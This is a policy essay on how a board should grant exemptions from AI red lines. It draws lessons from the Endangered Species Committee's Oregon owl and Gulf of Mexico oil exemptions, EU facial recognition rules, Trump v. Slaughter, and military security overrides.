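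The European approach is a poor model for the most dangerous AI systems. A government that floods a marsh can create another, though ecologists may dispute whether the new one is as good. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, the company can't create anything equivalent to what was lost. A duty to compensate could even do harm by letting the board feel that a large enough payment had settled the matter. The board should therefore decide on the findings before it sees what the applicant has offered to pay, and consider conditions only if the application passes.

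### Police use of live facial recognition

The closest existing AI case is the European Union's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places. The AI Act makes an exception where the technology is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people. The second is preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. The third is finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

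Police can use these exceptions only after their country passes a law allowing them, and a country may allow some and not others. If its parliament does nothing, the ban there is absolute. Drafters of an AI treaty could copy this rule, since it lets cautious countries refuse exemptions without persuading the others.

Where national law allows the exceptions, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or independent authority must then approve each use in advance, on objective evidence, and limit its duration, area and the people it targets. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete all data and results. Police must report each use to two national regulators, which send annual reports to the Commission. The Commission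 publishes totals without sensitive operational details, so outsiders will be able to see how often police used the exceptions but may struggle to judge whether a particular use was justified.

Suppose someone abducts a nine-year-old girl in Lyon, and France has passed the necessary law. A judge could approve a police request to scan faces at the city's two main railway stations for 48 hours, looking only for the girl. The judge would have to refuse a later request to scan a football crowd for known pickpockets, even if it would prevent many thefts, because ordinary theft is not on the list.

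The closed list is a real improvement on Section 7, under which any project can qualify if its benefits are large enough. With a closed list, a company cannot qualify for an unlisted use by claiming larger benefits. The judge's test is weaker, though, because the Act focuses on the harm that would follow if police did not use the system, which compares using it with doing nothing. A careful judge would read "strictly necessary" as a reason to ask whether officers with photographs at the station exits would do as well, but a drafter should write that question into the law.

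The emergency rule works because police can end a scan and delete its results, although they cannot undo an arrest the scan led to. A similar rule might suit an AI laboratory that needs to run a forbidden model in a sealed facility during an outbreak. It would not suit a public release, because refusing permission afterwards could not undo it.

A Hungarian law shows how such a rule may depend on its definitions. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify attendees, who can be fined. None of the exceptions in the AI Act covers this use. But the Act's ban applies only to live identification, and its rules for searching recorded footage are looser. To prevent evasion, the Act counts identification after a short delay as live, but it does not define "short". A red line on releasing a model will have a similar weak point if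 a company can offer the model to a few thousand "trusted partners" and call that testing. The law should define release by who can use the model and what they can do with it, so that a company cannot avoid the rule by renaming the arrangement.

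## Who decides, and how private pressure is kept out

The Interior Secretary chairs the Endangered Species Committee, which has seven votes. The other federal members are the Secretaries of Agriculture and the Army, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the marine fisheries service. The seventh vote belongs to the affected state. The President appoints the state's representative from names the state puts forward. If a project affects several states, their representatives share that vote and decide together how to cast it.

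The five votes needed for an exemption must come from the members themselves. Under the Committee's regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, a member can send a deputy to routine meetings, but the deputy cannot vote or count towards the quorum for a final decision. At least five senior people are therefore personally responsible for any exemption. An AI law should copy this rule, because a minister who sent a deputy to vote could later disown the decision.

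One weakness in the choice of seats is that some members will vote on their own department's projects. In the invented river case, the Secretary of the Army oversees the Corps of Engineers, which wants to dredge. An AI law should exclude any member whose department has applied for the exemption or plans to use the system.

### The hearing and the public meeting

An administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes within government agencies, runs the hearing on the Interior Secretary's behalf and has no vote. Biologists who worked on the consultation can testify but cannot advise the judge. The Committee must base its decision on the Secretary's report, the hearing record and any further evidence it gathers.

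The Committee must also announce its meetings and hearings in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and let the public attend. It must open its records to the public and publish a written decision.

An AI board could not copy this in full, because a hearing on a system that can guide a novice through making a pathogen would include test results too dangerous to publish. The board could hear that evidence in closed session, provided that the opponents can send experts with security clearance to question the witnesses. The notices, the arguments about benefits and the vote can stay public because they would not reveal dangerous information.

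### The Oregon timber sales

The Oregon application went through all of these steps. The northern spotted owl depends throughout its life on old-growth forest, which loggers value for the same features that suit the owl. In 1987 the Fish and Wildlife Service turned down a petition to list the owl, but it listed the owl as threatened on 26 June 1990. Des Rosiers records that on the same day Agriculture Secretary Clayton Yeutter and Interior Secretary Manuel Lujan, both members of the Committee, said they wanted Congress to broaden the Committee's mandate. That October, Senator Bob Packwood of Oregon proposed convening the Committee immediately to resolve the owl dispute. Congress neither broadened the mandate nor convened the Committee.

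The Bureau of Land Management, an Interior Department agency, submitted its 1991 programme of timber sales in Oregon for consultation. The Service found that 52 of the sales, about a third of the programme, would jeopardise the owl. In September 1991 the Bureau applied to exempt 44 of them.

The government published five notices before the Committee met. Kranz contrasts these with the single uninformative notice that preceded the 15-minute meeting of 2026. The 1991 notices identified the applicant and the species, told people how to get a copy of the application, and listed the questions the hearing would examine. The government scheduled hearings for January and February 1992, and the Committee received Lujan's report on 15 April.

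The members met on 14 May. Lujan proposed rejecting 31 of the 44 sales, which left 13 to consider. The members accepted an amendment from John Knauss, the head of NOAA, to strengthen the mitigation measures. They then exempted the 13 sales by five votes to two, according to the Congressional Research Service. William Reilly, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, and Oregon's representative voted against.

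Lujan's role shows why the rule on conflicts of interest matters. He accepted the application from a bureau in his own department, appointed the judge, wrote the report, chaired the meeting and voted for the exemption. He also recommended against most of what the bureau wanted, but the process should not depend on an official's willingness to oppose his own department.

### The meetings at the White House

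On 6 May, eight days before the vote, newspapers carried Associated Press and Reuters reports that the White House had summoned at least three members and pressed them to vote for the exemption. The reports relied on two anonymous officials. The Interior Department's spokesman confirmed that Lujan and Reilly had met Yeutter, by then President George H. W. Bush's domestic policy adviser, but said that nobody would dictate a member's vote.

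Victor Sher, the lead lawyer for the environmental groups that challenged the exemption, later gave a court a fuller account, based on administration sources he would not name. They said that Knauss had met Yeutter on 28 April and several times afterwards, and that Reilly had met Yeutter on 5 May and again the day before the vote. By Sher's account, White House staff had told members that an exemption was extremely important politically, and on the morning of the vote Knauss's staff and the White House had exchanged drafts of an amendment to the decision, which most members first saw at the meeting. Sher also said that the pressure might have changed at least one vote. Without that vote the exemption would have failed, because four votes were not enough.

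This is second-hand evidence from one side's lawyer, and the government neither admitted nor denied it in court. Reilly voted against the exemption after two of the alleged meetings, so he was able to resist the pressure. The amendment may have helped the owl, if it was the one Knauss offered to strengthen the mitigation measures. But the environmental groups had no chance to answer arguments they never heard, and they learned of the meetings only because officials leaked word of them.

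### The ruling in Portland Audubon

In February 1993 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* that such contacts would be illegal. The court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. When an agency is deciding a particular dispute, on a formal record, after an opportunity for a hearing, that law prohibits its decision-makers and interested outsiders from communicating privately about the merits. The Committee met all three conditions because it rules on individual applications, and the Endangered Species Act requires it to decide "on the record" and to take the judge's hearing into account.

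The government argued that the ban did not cover the President or his staff. Among its reasons was that the President has no greater interest in a case than the public has. The court replied that the head of the government has an interest in every agency proceeding, and that no one's private messages are more likely than his to influence an agency. The government also argued that the President could not be an outsider to a committee of his own subordinates. In response, the court cited a 1954 Supreme Court decision that stopped an Attorney General from dictating decisions to an immigration board whose members he appointed and could dismiss. Congress had given the exemption decision to the Committee, so the President had no part in it.

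The government's last argument was that the Constitution barred Congress from interfering with the President's power to guide his officials. The court held that this power does not extend to lobbying behind the scenes in a case that officials must decide as judges would. It relied partly on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let Congress protect some officials from dismissal. Judge Alfred Goodwin agreed that the ban covered the executive and cabinet-level officials in the case, but he would not have decided whether it covered the President, because nobody had shown that Bush had contacted a member.

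The environmental groups had asked for permission to question officials and demand White House documents. The court refused and sent the matter back to the Committee for a hearing. In a separate order, *Portland Audubon Soc. v. Oregon Lands Coalition* (1993), the Ninth Circuit gave the Committee seven days to borrow an administrative law judge from a neutral agency. The judge had 30 days, or 45 if there was good reason, to report who had said what to whom and what effect it had. The White House staff named in the allegations could take part and present evidence.

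Bill Clinton had replaced Bush three weeks before the ruling. The Bureau withdrew its exemption request on 19 April 1993, which ended the lawsuit, and later removed the 13 sales from its programme. No court decided whether the meetings had taken place as described, whether they had changed a vote, what the penalty should have been, or whether the 13 sales had met the test for an exemption.

Opponents of logging did not always deliberate in public either. A court found that the expert team that drew up the Clinton administration's new plan for the region's forests had broken the rules on open meetings and balanced membership. But the judge declined to stop the government from using the team's work (Swedlow 2003), and rules on openness have little force if the people who break them can keep the result.

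### A contact rule for an AI board

The Administrative Procedure Act's remedy for private messages is mild. The agency must put the message on the public record, and it may require the party that sent it to show why that party should not lose the case. The risk of losing would deter a company that has applied for an exemption, but it would do little to deter a president's adviser, who has no application before the agency.

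An AI law could instead penalise members who conceal private contact. Members would have to publish a note of any private contact about a pending application within two working days, whether it came from the company, a rival, a minister or the head of government. Members who reported the contact would keep their vote, while those who concealed it would lose their vote on that application, and the board would still need five votes. If reported contact also disqualified members, an opponent could remove a sympathetic member by telephoning them.

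The ban on private contact should start when the developer asks for a formal assessment, before it applies for an exemption. Executives of large AI companies regularly meet ministers for other reasons, and nobody can reconstruct what they discussed. The law could allow these meetings to continue while an application is pending if an official takes notes and sends the board a copy.

### Five votes when six members share a boss

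A requirement for five votes out of seven protects better against pressure if members yield independently than if they tend to yield together.

Suppose all seven members think the board should refuse an application, and each has a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) of yielding to pressure to approve it. If they yield independently, the chance that exactly five yield is 21 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7², or 2.5 per cent, because there are 21 ways to pick five members from seven. Adding the chances that six or all seven yield gives a 2.9 per cent chance that at least five do.

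If six of the members answer to one president and always vote together, their shared decision settles the matter. The chance of a wrongful exemption is then 30 per cent, whatever the seventh member does. That is ten times as high as before, under the same voting rule.

| How the members respond to pressure | Five votes needed | Six votes needed | All seven needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven decide independently | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
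| Three move together, four decide independently | 10% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Six move together, one decides independently | 30% | 30% | 9% |

Raising the requirement from five votes to six doesn't reduce the risk if six members vote together. Dividing the appointments so that only three members answer to the same person cuts the risk from 30 to 10 per cent with the same number of votes required. Requiring all seven votes would also help, but one stubborn member could then block every exemption.

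The Committee is closest to the bottom row. All six federal members serve at the President's pleasure, as the Ninth Circuit noted, and he also appoints the state's representative. But the row exaggerates the danger, because Reilly served the same President as the others and still voted no. The top row is unrealistic for AI. An industry campaign could reach all seven members at once, whoever had appointed them, so separate appointments would not remove the need for a ban on private contacts.

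### Ministers or an independent commission

The great advantage of a committee of ministers is that voters know whom to blame for its decisions. Ministers also control the departments that must enforce an exemption's conditions, so they cannot say someone else failed to enforce them. But the head of government can usually dismiss ministers, which gives the top AI companies a strong reason to lobby that one person. Ministers are also unlikely to understand the evidence without help.

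An independent commission could have full-time, technically trained members who serve fixed terms and are chosen by different appointers, which would bring it nearer to the top row of the table. That would be enough in many countries, but in the United States the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has removed most of the protection that fixed terms gave. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his priorities, although the statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that officials who use the President's power must answer to him, since otherwise the public cannot hold anyone responsible. That reasoning is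 also the strongest argument against an independent AI commission in any country, because voters can neither elect nor remove its members.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in a separate ruling on the same day. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* that the exception rests on history, because the country's first two national banks were also independent of the President. A new AI commission could argue that political interference would be as dangerous in its field as in monetary policy, but it would have no such historical precedent.

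The ruling also took away one of the precedents behind *Portland Audubon*. The ban on private contacts may well survive, since *Slaughter* was about dismissal, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. But the ban does not stop a president from demanding a result in public, or protect a member from dismissal afterwards. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), on which the *Slaughter* majority relied, the Court said that a president might properly dismiss an official for a decision in such a case once the official had made it.

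Congress can still use quorums and supermajorities. Suppose an AI board has seven members, with no more than four from one party, and needs six present to act and five votes to grant an exemption. The President's party would then need at least one vote from outside the party. A president who dismissed the three minority members would leave the board with four, too few to grant an exemption, until the Senate confirmed replacements. He could get around this by nominating compliant people who belong to the other party in name only.

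The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can leave an agency slow or unable to act. This is a serious problem for a body that must issue regulations or bring lawsuits, but a small one for a board that only grants exemptions, because the prohibition stands while the board cannot meet. The board should have no other job, because if it also enforced the red line, a president could stop enforcement by emptying its seats.

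### Courts and legislatures

Federal judges in the ordinary American courts serve for life, cannot hear one side in private, and are used to working from a record. A drafter wants these qualities, and the European Union's rule on live facial recognition already relies on courts or independent authorities. A judge can decide whether a search for an abducted child is on a closed list of purposes. It is harder for a judge to decide whether the benefits of a dangerous system clearly outweigh those of its alternatives, and in the Tellico case the Supreme Court doubted that judges could or should make such comparisons. A special tribunal, like the court that hears tax disputes, could have technically trained judges, but *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect them from dismissal.

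Courts are better suited to reviewing an exemption than to granting one. They can check that the board made each finding, relied on the public record and obeyed the rule on private contacts. The law should put the exemption on hold until the court has ruled, because a ruling cannot undo the release of a model's weights.

The remaining option is a vote by the legislature. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress ban the government from using AI in the fields most open to abuse, which could include criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and military deployment at home. To use a system in one of these fields, the President would have to send Congress a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards, its test results, who may operate it and for what. Congress could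 amend the terms and add an expiry date, then pass an ordinary law permitting only that system. The ban would still apply to everything else, except narrow AI systems and testing, which Congress would approve in advance.

O'Keefe's main argument is that human officials restrain a government because they can refuse illegal orders and fear prosecution, while an AI system might obey any order and could do the work of a whole department. The design of such a system would therefore matter at least as much as the choice of a department head, whom the Senate already has to confirm. He adds that legislators cannot write rules for every design choice in advance but can more easily judge a particular system presented to them.

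He thinks the strongest objection is that Congress is gridlocked, polarised and short of expertise, and could cripple the government's ability to use AI. He replies that automating the executive branch with no more oversight than it has now would be worse. He would also give Congress its own AI research office, with separate majority and minority staff and secure computers for examining classified systems, though he concedes that this alone is unlikely to get Congress to act.

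Gridlock is less of a problem for a red line than for most laws, because a legislature that fails to act leaves the prohibition in place. A more serious objection is that legislators do not have to make findings, keep a record or avoid private meetings. A company legally barred from contacting members of an exemption board in private could still lobby every member of Congress. O'Keefe's applicants are government agencies, which can be as persistent as companies but do not fund election campaigns.

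His plan also lets agencies develop and test systems without approval, which makes sense if the danger lies in how officials use them. For a capability red line, approval after development and testing would come too late, because the danger may begin when the developer trains the model or when somebody steals it.

In an American law, a vote of Congress therefore suits the government's own most dangerous uses of AI, which should be few and which the public has most reason to debate. Companies should apply to the single-purpose board. That board would be weaker than an independent commission in a country that can protect commissioners' terms, but a president who wanted it to grant an exemption would have to persuade someone outside his own party or wait for the Senate.

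## The national security override

An exemption under the Endangered Species Act normally requires a hearing, a set of findings and five votes. Section 7(j), which Congress added in 1978 with the rest of the exemption process, lets the Secretary of Defense bypass most of this. If the Secretary finds that an exemption is "necessary for reasons of national security", the Committee "shall grant" it, whatever else the Act requires.

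The one-sentence clause does not define national security, set a standard of evidence or limit how long an exemption can last. It covers "any agency action", so the Defense Department need not be involved in the project. In 1973 John Dingell told the House that the Act would bind even the Air Force. Five years later Congress gave the Defense Department, which includes the Air Force, a way to obtain exemptions, but no Defense Secretary used it for 47 years.

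Nobody therefore knew how much of the ordinary procedure would still apply after a security finding. Kranz notes that in 2017 the Congressional Research Service assumed the Committee would still have to meet, receive the Interior Secretary's report and formally vote, although members would have to vote yes. On that reading, the public would at least see what harm an exemption would do before it took effect. In March 2026 the Trump administration interpreted the clause as also removing the requirements for an application, a hearing and a report.

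### The whale and the drilling programme

Rice's whale lives in the Gulf of Mexico, and in 2022 the National Marine Fisheries Service estimated that 51 were left. Experts consider ship collisions a significant threat to its survival and think the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill contributed to some deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). Two Interior Department bureaus run the federal drilling programme in the Gulf, one leasing the seabed and the other enforcing safety rules. Each wildlife service has written a biological opinion on the programme. The Fish and Wildlife Service's opinion, from 2018, found that the work was unlikely to jeopardise the species that agency oversees.

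Environmental groups sued over the marine service's 2020 opinion, arguing that the service had underestimated the risk of future oil spills and required too few safeguards. In August 2024 a federal court in Maryland set the opinion aside. Companies warned that a gap between the old opinion and a new one could halt or seriously slow all drilling in the Gulf. The court delayed the effect of its ruling until December 2024, then until 21 May 2025. The service issued a new opinion on 20 May, and work continued without interruption.

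The 2025 opinion covers 95 million acres and every stage of the work, from selling a lease to removing the platform. The service concluded that ships serving the oil industry were likely to jeopardise Rice's whale, and it offered a reasonable and prudent alternative, a set of steps to avoid hitting the whales, which the companies accepted. That should have ruled out an ordinary exemption, since the Committee must first find that no such alternative exists.

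### Eighteen days from finding to exemption

On 13 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, sent his finding to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who chairs the Committee. The United States was at war with Iran, and the request came amid oil shocks, the Canadian radio station CKOM reported.

Hegseth did not argue that the whale measures were hindering the oil industry that day. His concern was the lawsuits over the biological opinions. As the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* summarises the finding, he saw a substantial risk that a court would set the current opinions aside, which would halt work in the Gulf and stop new approvals. The lawsuits also took up the time of officials who should be issuing permits, he wrote, and the uncertainty discouraged companies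 from planning ahead. A loss of Gulf oil would weaken military readiness, raise energy prices and help adversaries such as Iran and Russia. He acknowledged that drilling did not face a halt at the time, but thought it necessary to "eliminate the threat of vacatur, rather than waiting to see if it materializes". (Vacatur is a court's setting aside of an official decision.)

Burgum announced the meeting on 16 March in a notice that did not mention national security. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued two days later. On 27 March Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington refused to stop the meeting. He reasoned that courts can normally review only an agency's final action, and that announcing or holding a meeting probably was not one.

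The Committee met on 31 March and unanimously exempted the programme. The public could watch online. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes, according to the challengers' petition to a federal appeals court, which Particle News' *Conservation Groups Take Gulf ESA Exemption to DC Appeals Court* summarises. All six federal members signed the order, but no state representative did.

The Interior Department confirmed in court that it had received no application for an exemption. The government had approved BP's plan for new deepwater wells on the day of Hegseth's finding, but BP said that it had not asked for an exemption. In an ordinary case, the applicant has to explain why the project cannot comply, answer questions under oath and pay for mitigation. Because there was no applicant in this case, nobody did.

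### What the order lifted and what it kept

The order, attached to the American Energy Association's *Petition for Review* (2026), exempts the two bureaus from consulting the wildlife services about oil and gas work in the Gulf and from the duty to avoid jeopardizing listed species or damaging critical habitat. Operators who kill or injure listed animals during that work no longer violate the Act.

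The Committee reasoned that Section 7(j) applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act, and that "any other provision" includes the rules on applications, the tests for granting them, and the duty to order mitigation. It also argued more narrowly that the mitigation duty did not apply because the Act makes "the exemption applicant" carry out and pay for the mitigation, and here there was no applicant.

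The exemption is also far broader than the earlier ones. In 1992 the Committee exempted 13 timber sales. In 2026 it exempted every existing lease in the area and every lease sold until about 2029, for as long as the work lasts. The 2025 opinion assumes that a lease can last 40 years, so a platform built on a lease sold in 2029 could still be exempt in 2069. A war is unlikely to be the reason for an exemption that long.

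The members kept some protections, but it is unclear which. They ordered the bureaus to continue the "avoidance or minimization measures" described in the action that the wildlife services had reviewed. Read strictly, that covers only the precautions the bureaus had proposed themselves, and the Congressional Research Service reads the order this way. The services' biologists added the steps to avoid hitting the 51 Rice's whales, such as slowing ships, so those steps may have lapsed. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program counts them among the measures that continue, but does not see how anyone could enforce them under the Act once the work is exempt.

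An AI exemption could easily leave the same doubt about which safeguards apply. If a security official exempts a model "together with its existing safeguards", the developer may claim that the phrase covers the filters in its original plan but not the access controls that the assessors later required. The exemption should list each condition in full and name the person who must carry it out.

### Whether there was a conflict to resolve

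Critics mainly object that the drilling and the Act were not in conflict. The environmental law group Earthjustice's *Gulf Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration* points out that officials had not refused any oil or gas proposal or permit in the Gulf because of the Act. Drillers had recently told a federal court that the existing protections were not disrupting their work. To support his claim that uncertainty was harming the industry, Hegseth cited one trade press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit.

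The government's case has some merit. Oil matters more in wartime, wells and platforms take years to plan, and the marine service had replaced its last opinion with one day to spare. An official responsible for military fuel might reasonably dislike depending on so narrow a margin.

But the feared halt would happen only if the plaintiffs won, the judge set the opinion aside instead of ordering the service to correct it, and the judge also refused the service enough time to write another. If the chances of these three steps were, to use invented figures, 50, 50 and 10 per cent, the chance of a halt would be 2.5 per cent. In 2024 the first two steps happened, but the court gave the service nine months to write a new opinion.

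A narrower exemption would have dealt with the main danger Hegseth described, a sudden halt to drilling. He could have asked for one that took effect only if a court set the opinion aside, lasted until the service replaced it, and kept the whale measures in the meantime. The lawsuits would still have taken up officials' time. Section 7(j) did not require him to consider a narrower exemption, and the Committee had no power to ask about one.

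If the risk of a lawsuit is enough to justify an exemption, as he reasoned, then nearly every project with a biological opinion and some link to security could qualify, because anyone affected by an opinion can challenge it in court. The Congressional Research Service suggests officials might try the same approach for oil in other regions, water supply or fishing. President Trump had already raised the possibility of a security exemption for commercial space projects in an August 2025 order.

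### Eight months on where to sue

The exemption's first effect in court was to end the lawsuit that Hegseth had given as a reason for it. In June 2026 the Maryland court dismissed the environmental groups' challenge to the 2025 opinion as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to settle. *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026) and *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas* (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, both attribute the dismissal to the exemption. The case ended without a ruling on whether the marine service had judged the danger to the whales correctly.

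The challenges to the exemption itself began in the district court in Washington. The Center for Biological Diversity amended its complaint on the day of the vote, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and a coalition led by Healthy Gulf sued within two days. All three argued that Hegseth's finding was arbitrary, the usual ground for overturning an American agency's decision. The coalition also argued that the Committee had skipped required procedures, that it had to order mitigation, and that it could exempt only a particular project, not a whole industry's work in the Gulf.

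The Justice Department responded that the groups had sued in the wrong court. It made this argument against the Center in May, as Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* (2026) reports, and against NRDC in June. The U.S. government's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) relies on Section 7(n), which sends challenges to the Committee's exemption decisions directly to the courts of appeals.

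Section 7(n), the special route to the appeals courts, covers decisions that the Committee makes under Section 7(h), the subsection that contains the ordinary findings and votes. In its amended complaint, NRDC (2026) argued that this route did not apply because the Committee had followed none of the 7(h) procedure and had acted under 7(j) alone. In July NRDC (2026) added that the Committee could not escape the district court by labeling its order a 7(h) decision. The government was indeed using 7(h) selectively, treating the exemption as a 7(h) decision when choosing the court and as free of 7(h) when explaining why there was no hearing.

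Judge Contreras nevertheless dismissed the Healthy Gulf case on 23 November, holding that Congress had sent such challenges to the courts of appeals, even when plaintiffs allege that the government skipped procedures. The Justice Department counted it as the third dismissal involving the exemption, after others on 16 and 20 November, according to *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (2026), a report on an animal advocacy site. The ruling is sensible as a reading of the statute, since it would be odd if an exemption with less procedure also received a different kind of review. But Contreras did not decide whether the exemption is lawful.

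That question is now before the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, in a case that consolidates several petitions. Conservation groups had also petitioned the appeals court in Washington, although the Committee had written in its order that only the Fifth Circuit or the Eleventh, which includes Florida and Alabama, could hear a challenge. The American Energy Association, a pro-industry membership group, filed in the Fifth Circuit on 13 April, but its petition contains no objection to the order. A group that supports a decision may still gain by challenging it, because an early petition can help determine which court hears everyone's case.

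As of early December 2026, eight months after the vote, no court had ruled on the merits. The Fifth Circuit will have to decide whether and how far judges may review a security finding, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess the executive's account of a threat. Kranz also questions whether winning on procedure would help. If the court sent the case back for a proper hearing, the Committee would hold one and grant the same exemption, because Section 7(j) gives it no choice. To succeed, a challenge therefore probably has to defeat the finding itself.

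### Security claims in disputes about AI

The long disuse of Section 7(j) is a poor guide to how often an AI version would be used. Defense Secretaries seldom had a stake in endangered species, but the armed forces want to use the most advanced AI systems, so the official with the power to lift an AI red line would often want to cross it.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how such an official can act against a company that sets its own red lines. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Defense Department would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger the government's systems. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability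 to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing in October. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The government's worry is partly reasonable, because an army that depends on software its supplier can alter or withhold is vulnerable, particularly if the supplier objects to the operation. But by the same reasoning, the means of enforcing a red line would be a defect, since a developer can only detect and stop a forbidden use if it has some influence over the model after selling it.

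A contract is therefore a weak way to limit government use. If a statute forbids a use, a developer that blocks it is complying with the law, and the government cannot so easily call the block a threat. The statute should also forbid agencies to penalise suppliers for refusing to take part in a prohibited use. O'Keefe's proposal that Congress approve each sensitive government use of AI would go further, because officials would have to make their security case to Congress before using the system.

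Anthropic did better in a federal court in California, which held in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The two results suggest that judges may be more willing to test a security claim when the law lets them examine something besides the security judgement, such as whether officials were punishing a critic. A drafter can write similar questions into the law, such as whether the minister considered a safer alternative, signed in person and stayed within the permitted uses. Judges can answer these even if they will not decide whether a threat is serious.

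Governments also use security claims to tighten limits on AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these events as signs of a licensing system in practice, although the President's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

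The withdrawal cost Anthropic money and inconvenienced its users, but the government could reverse it, and customers had the models back after 19 days. If a security official had instead permitted the release of a dangerous model's weights, nobody could have reversed that. The law might therefore let one official stop a release for, say, 30 days, but it should require more people and more evidence to lift a prohibition.

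A power to stop releases also needs limits, because an official could use it against a company that had annoyed the government. Anthropic was already in its dispute with the Pentagon when the June order arrived. A law requiring the Commerce Department to publish its reasons, at least in outline, would have made it easier to rule out a bad one.

### Waivers for weapons

US military rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, already include a waiver. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, does not ban these weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain systems before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary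 of Defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

This waiver is narrower than Section 7(j) because it removes only a review. A commander with an urgent need gets the weapon sooner, but the requirement for human judgement and control still applies. An AI red line could work the same way. In an emergency, the board might hold its hearing afterwards, but the conditions on containment, access and logging would apply from the start.

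The directive is also weak because it is the department's own policy. The department writes the rule, conducts the review and grants the waiver, and a later Secretary can change all three.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This avoids arguments over individual waivers, but it means that the Act's red lines do not cover some of the most dangerous uses, and no official has to explain why. A system that the army and the police both use is still covered because its use is not exclusively military, so governments have a reason to keep the two uses separate on paper.

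A case-by-case override is better than a general exclusion because each use produces a signed decision. The Gulf exemption was crude, but Hegseth had to put his reasons in writing, and his opponents could quote them.

### A security clause that can be tested

The Marine Mammal Protection Act, which protects whales, dolphins and seals, offers a tighter model than Section 7(j). It lets the Defense Secretary exempt the department's own activities when this is necessary for national defence, after conferring with the department responsible for the animals. Each exemption can last no longer than two years, and the Secretary must give Congress notice with reasons within 30 days. The Secretary can issue another exemption when the first expires, but must justify it again.

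In 2007 the Defense Department used this clause to exempt the Navy's sonar training from the marine mammal law for two years, on condition that crews took precautions such as posting trained lookouts. Environmental groups challenged the training under other laws, and in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled for the Navy. It gave great weight to sworn statements from senior officers about why the exercises mattered. Courts do defer to the military, but in this case they had detailed evidence from officers who could be held accountable for it.

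| | Section 7(j), as used in the Gulf | Marine Mammal Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose activities | Any federal agency's, including work by private companies | The Defense Department's own |
| Prior advice | None required | The Secretary must confer with the wildlife department |
| Duration | As long as the work lasts, perhaps 40 years or more | At most two years, renewable |
| Report to Congress | None required | Within 30 days, with reasons |

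For AI, which can do harm much faster than sonar training, a drafter should go further than the marine mammal law.

A minister who invokes the override should have to state in writing what the threat is, how the forbidden system would reduce it, and which safer options would not work. Named officials should supply the facts under oath, with a classified annex if necessary. The technical assessors should attach their own estimate of the danger, and the minister should have to answer it. A prediction that somebody may sue should never be enough to justify an override. The law can instead let judges delay the effect of a ruling, as the Maryland court did, so that the armed forces do not suddenly lose a system they rely on.

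An override should cover one system, one purpose and a named group of government users in a secure facility. It should never allow a developer to publish a model's weights or sell the forbidden ability to the public. For example, if an unknown disease is spreading through a military base, the defence ministry has a good reason to immediately use the system from the company that designs defences against engineered pathogens, in a sealed laboratory. It has no security reason to let the company sell the system to the public, since any hostile state could then buy it too.

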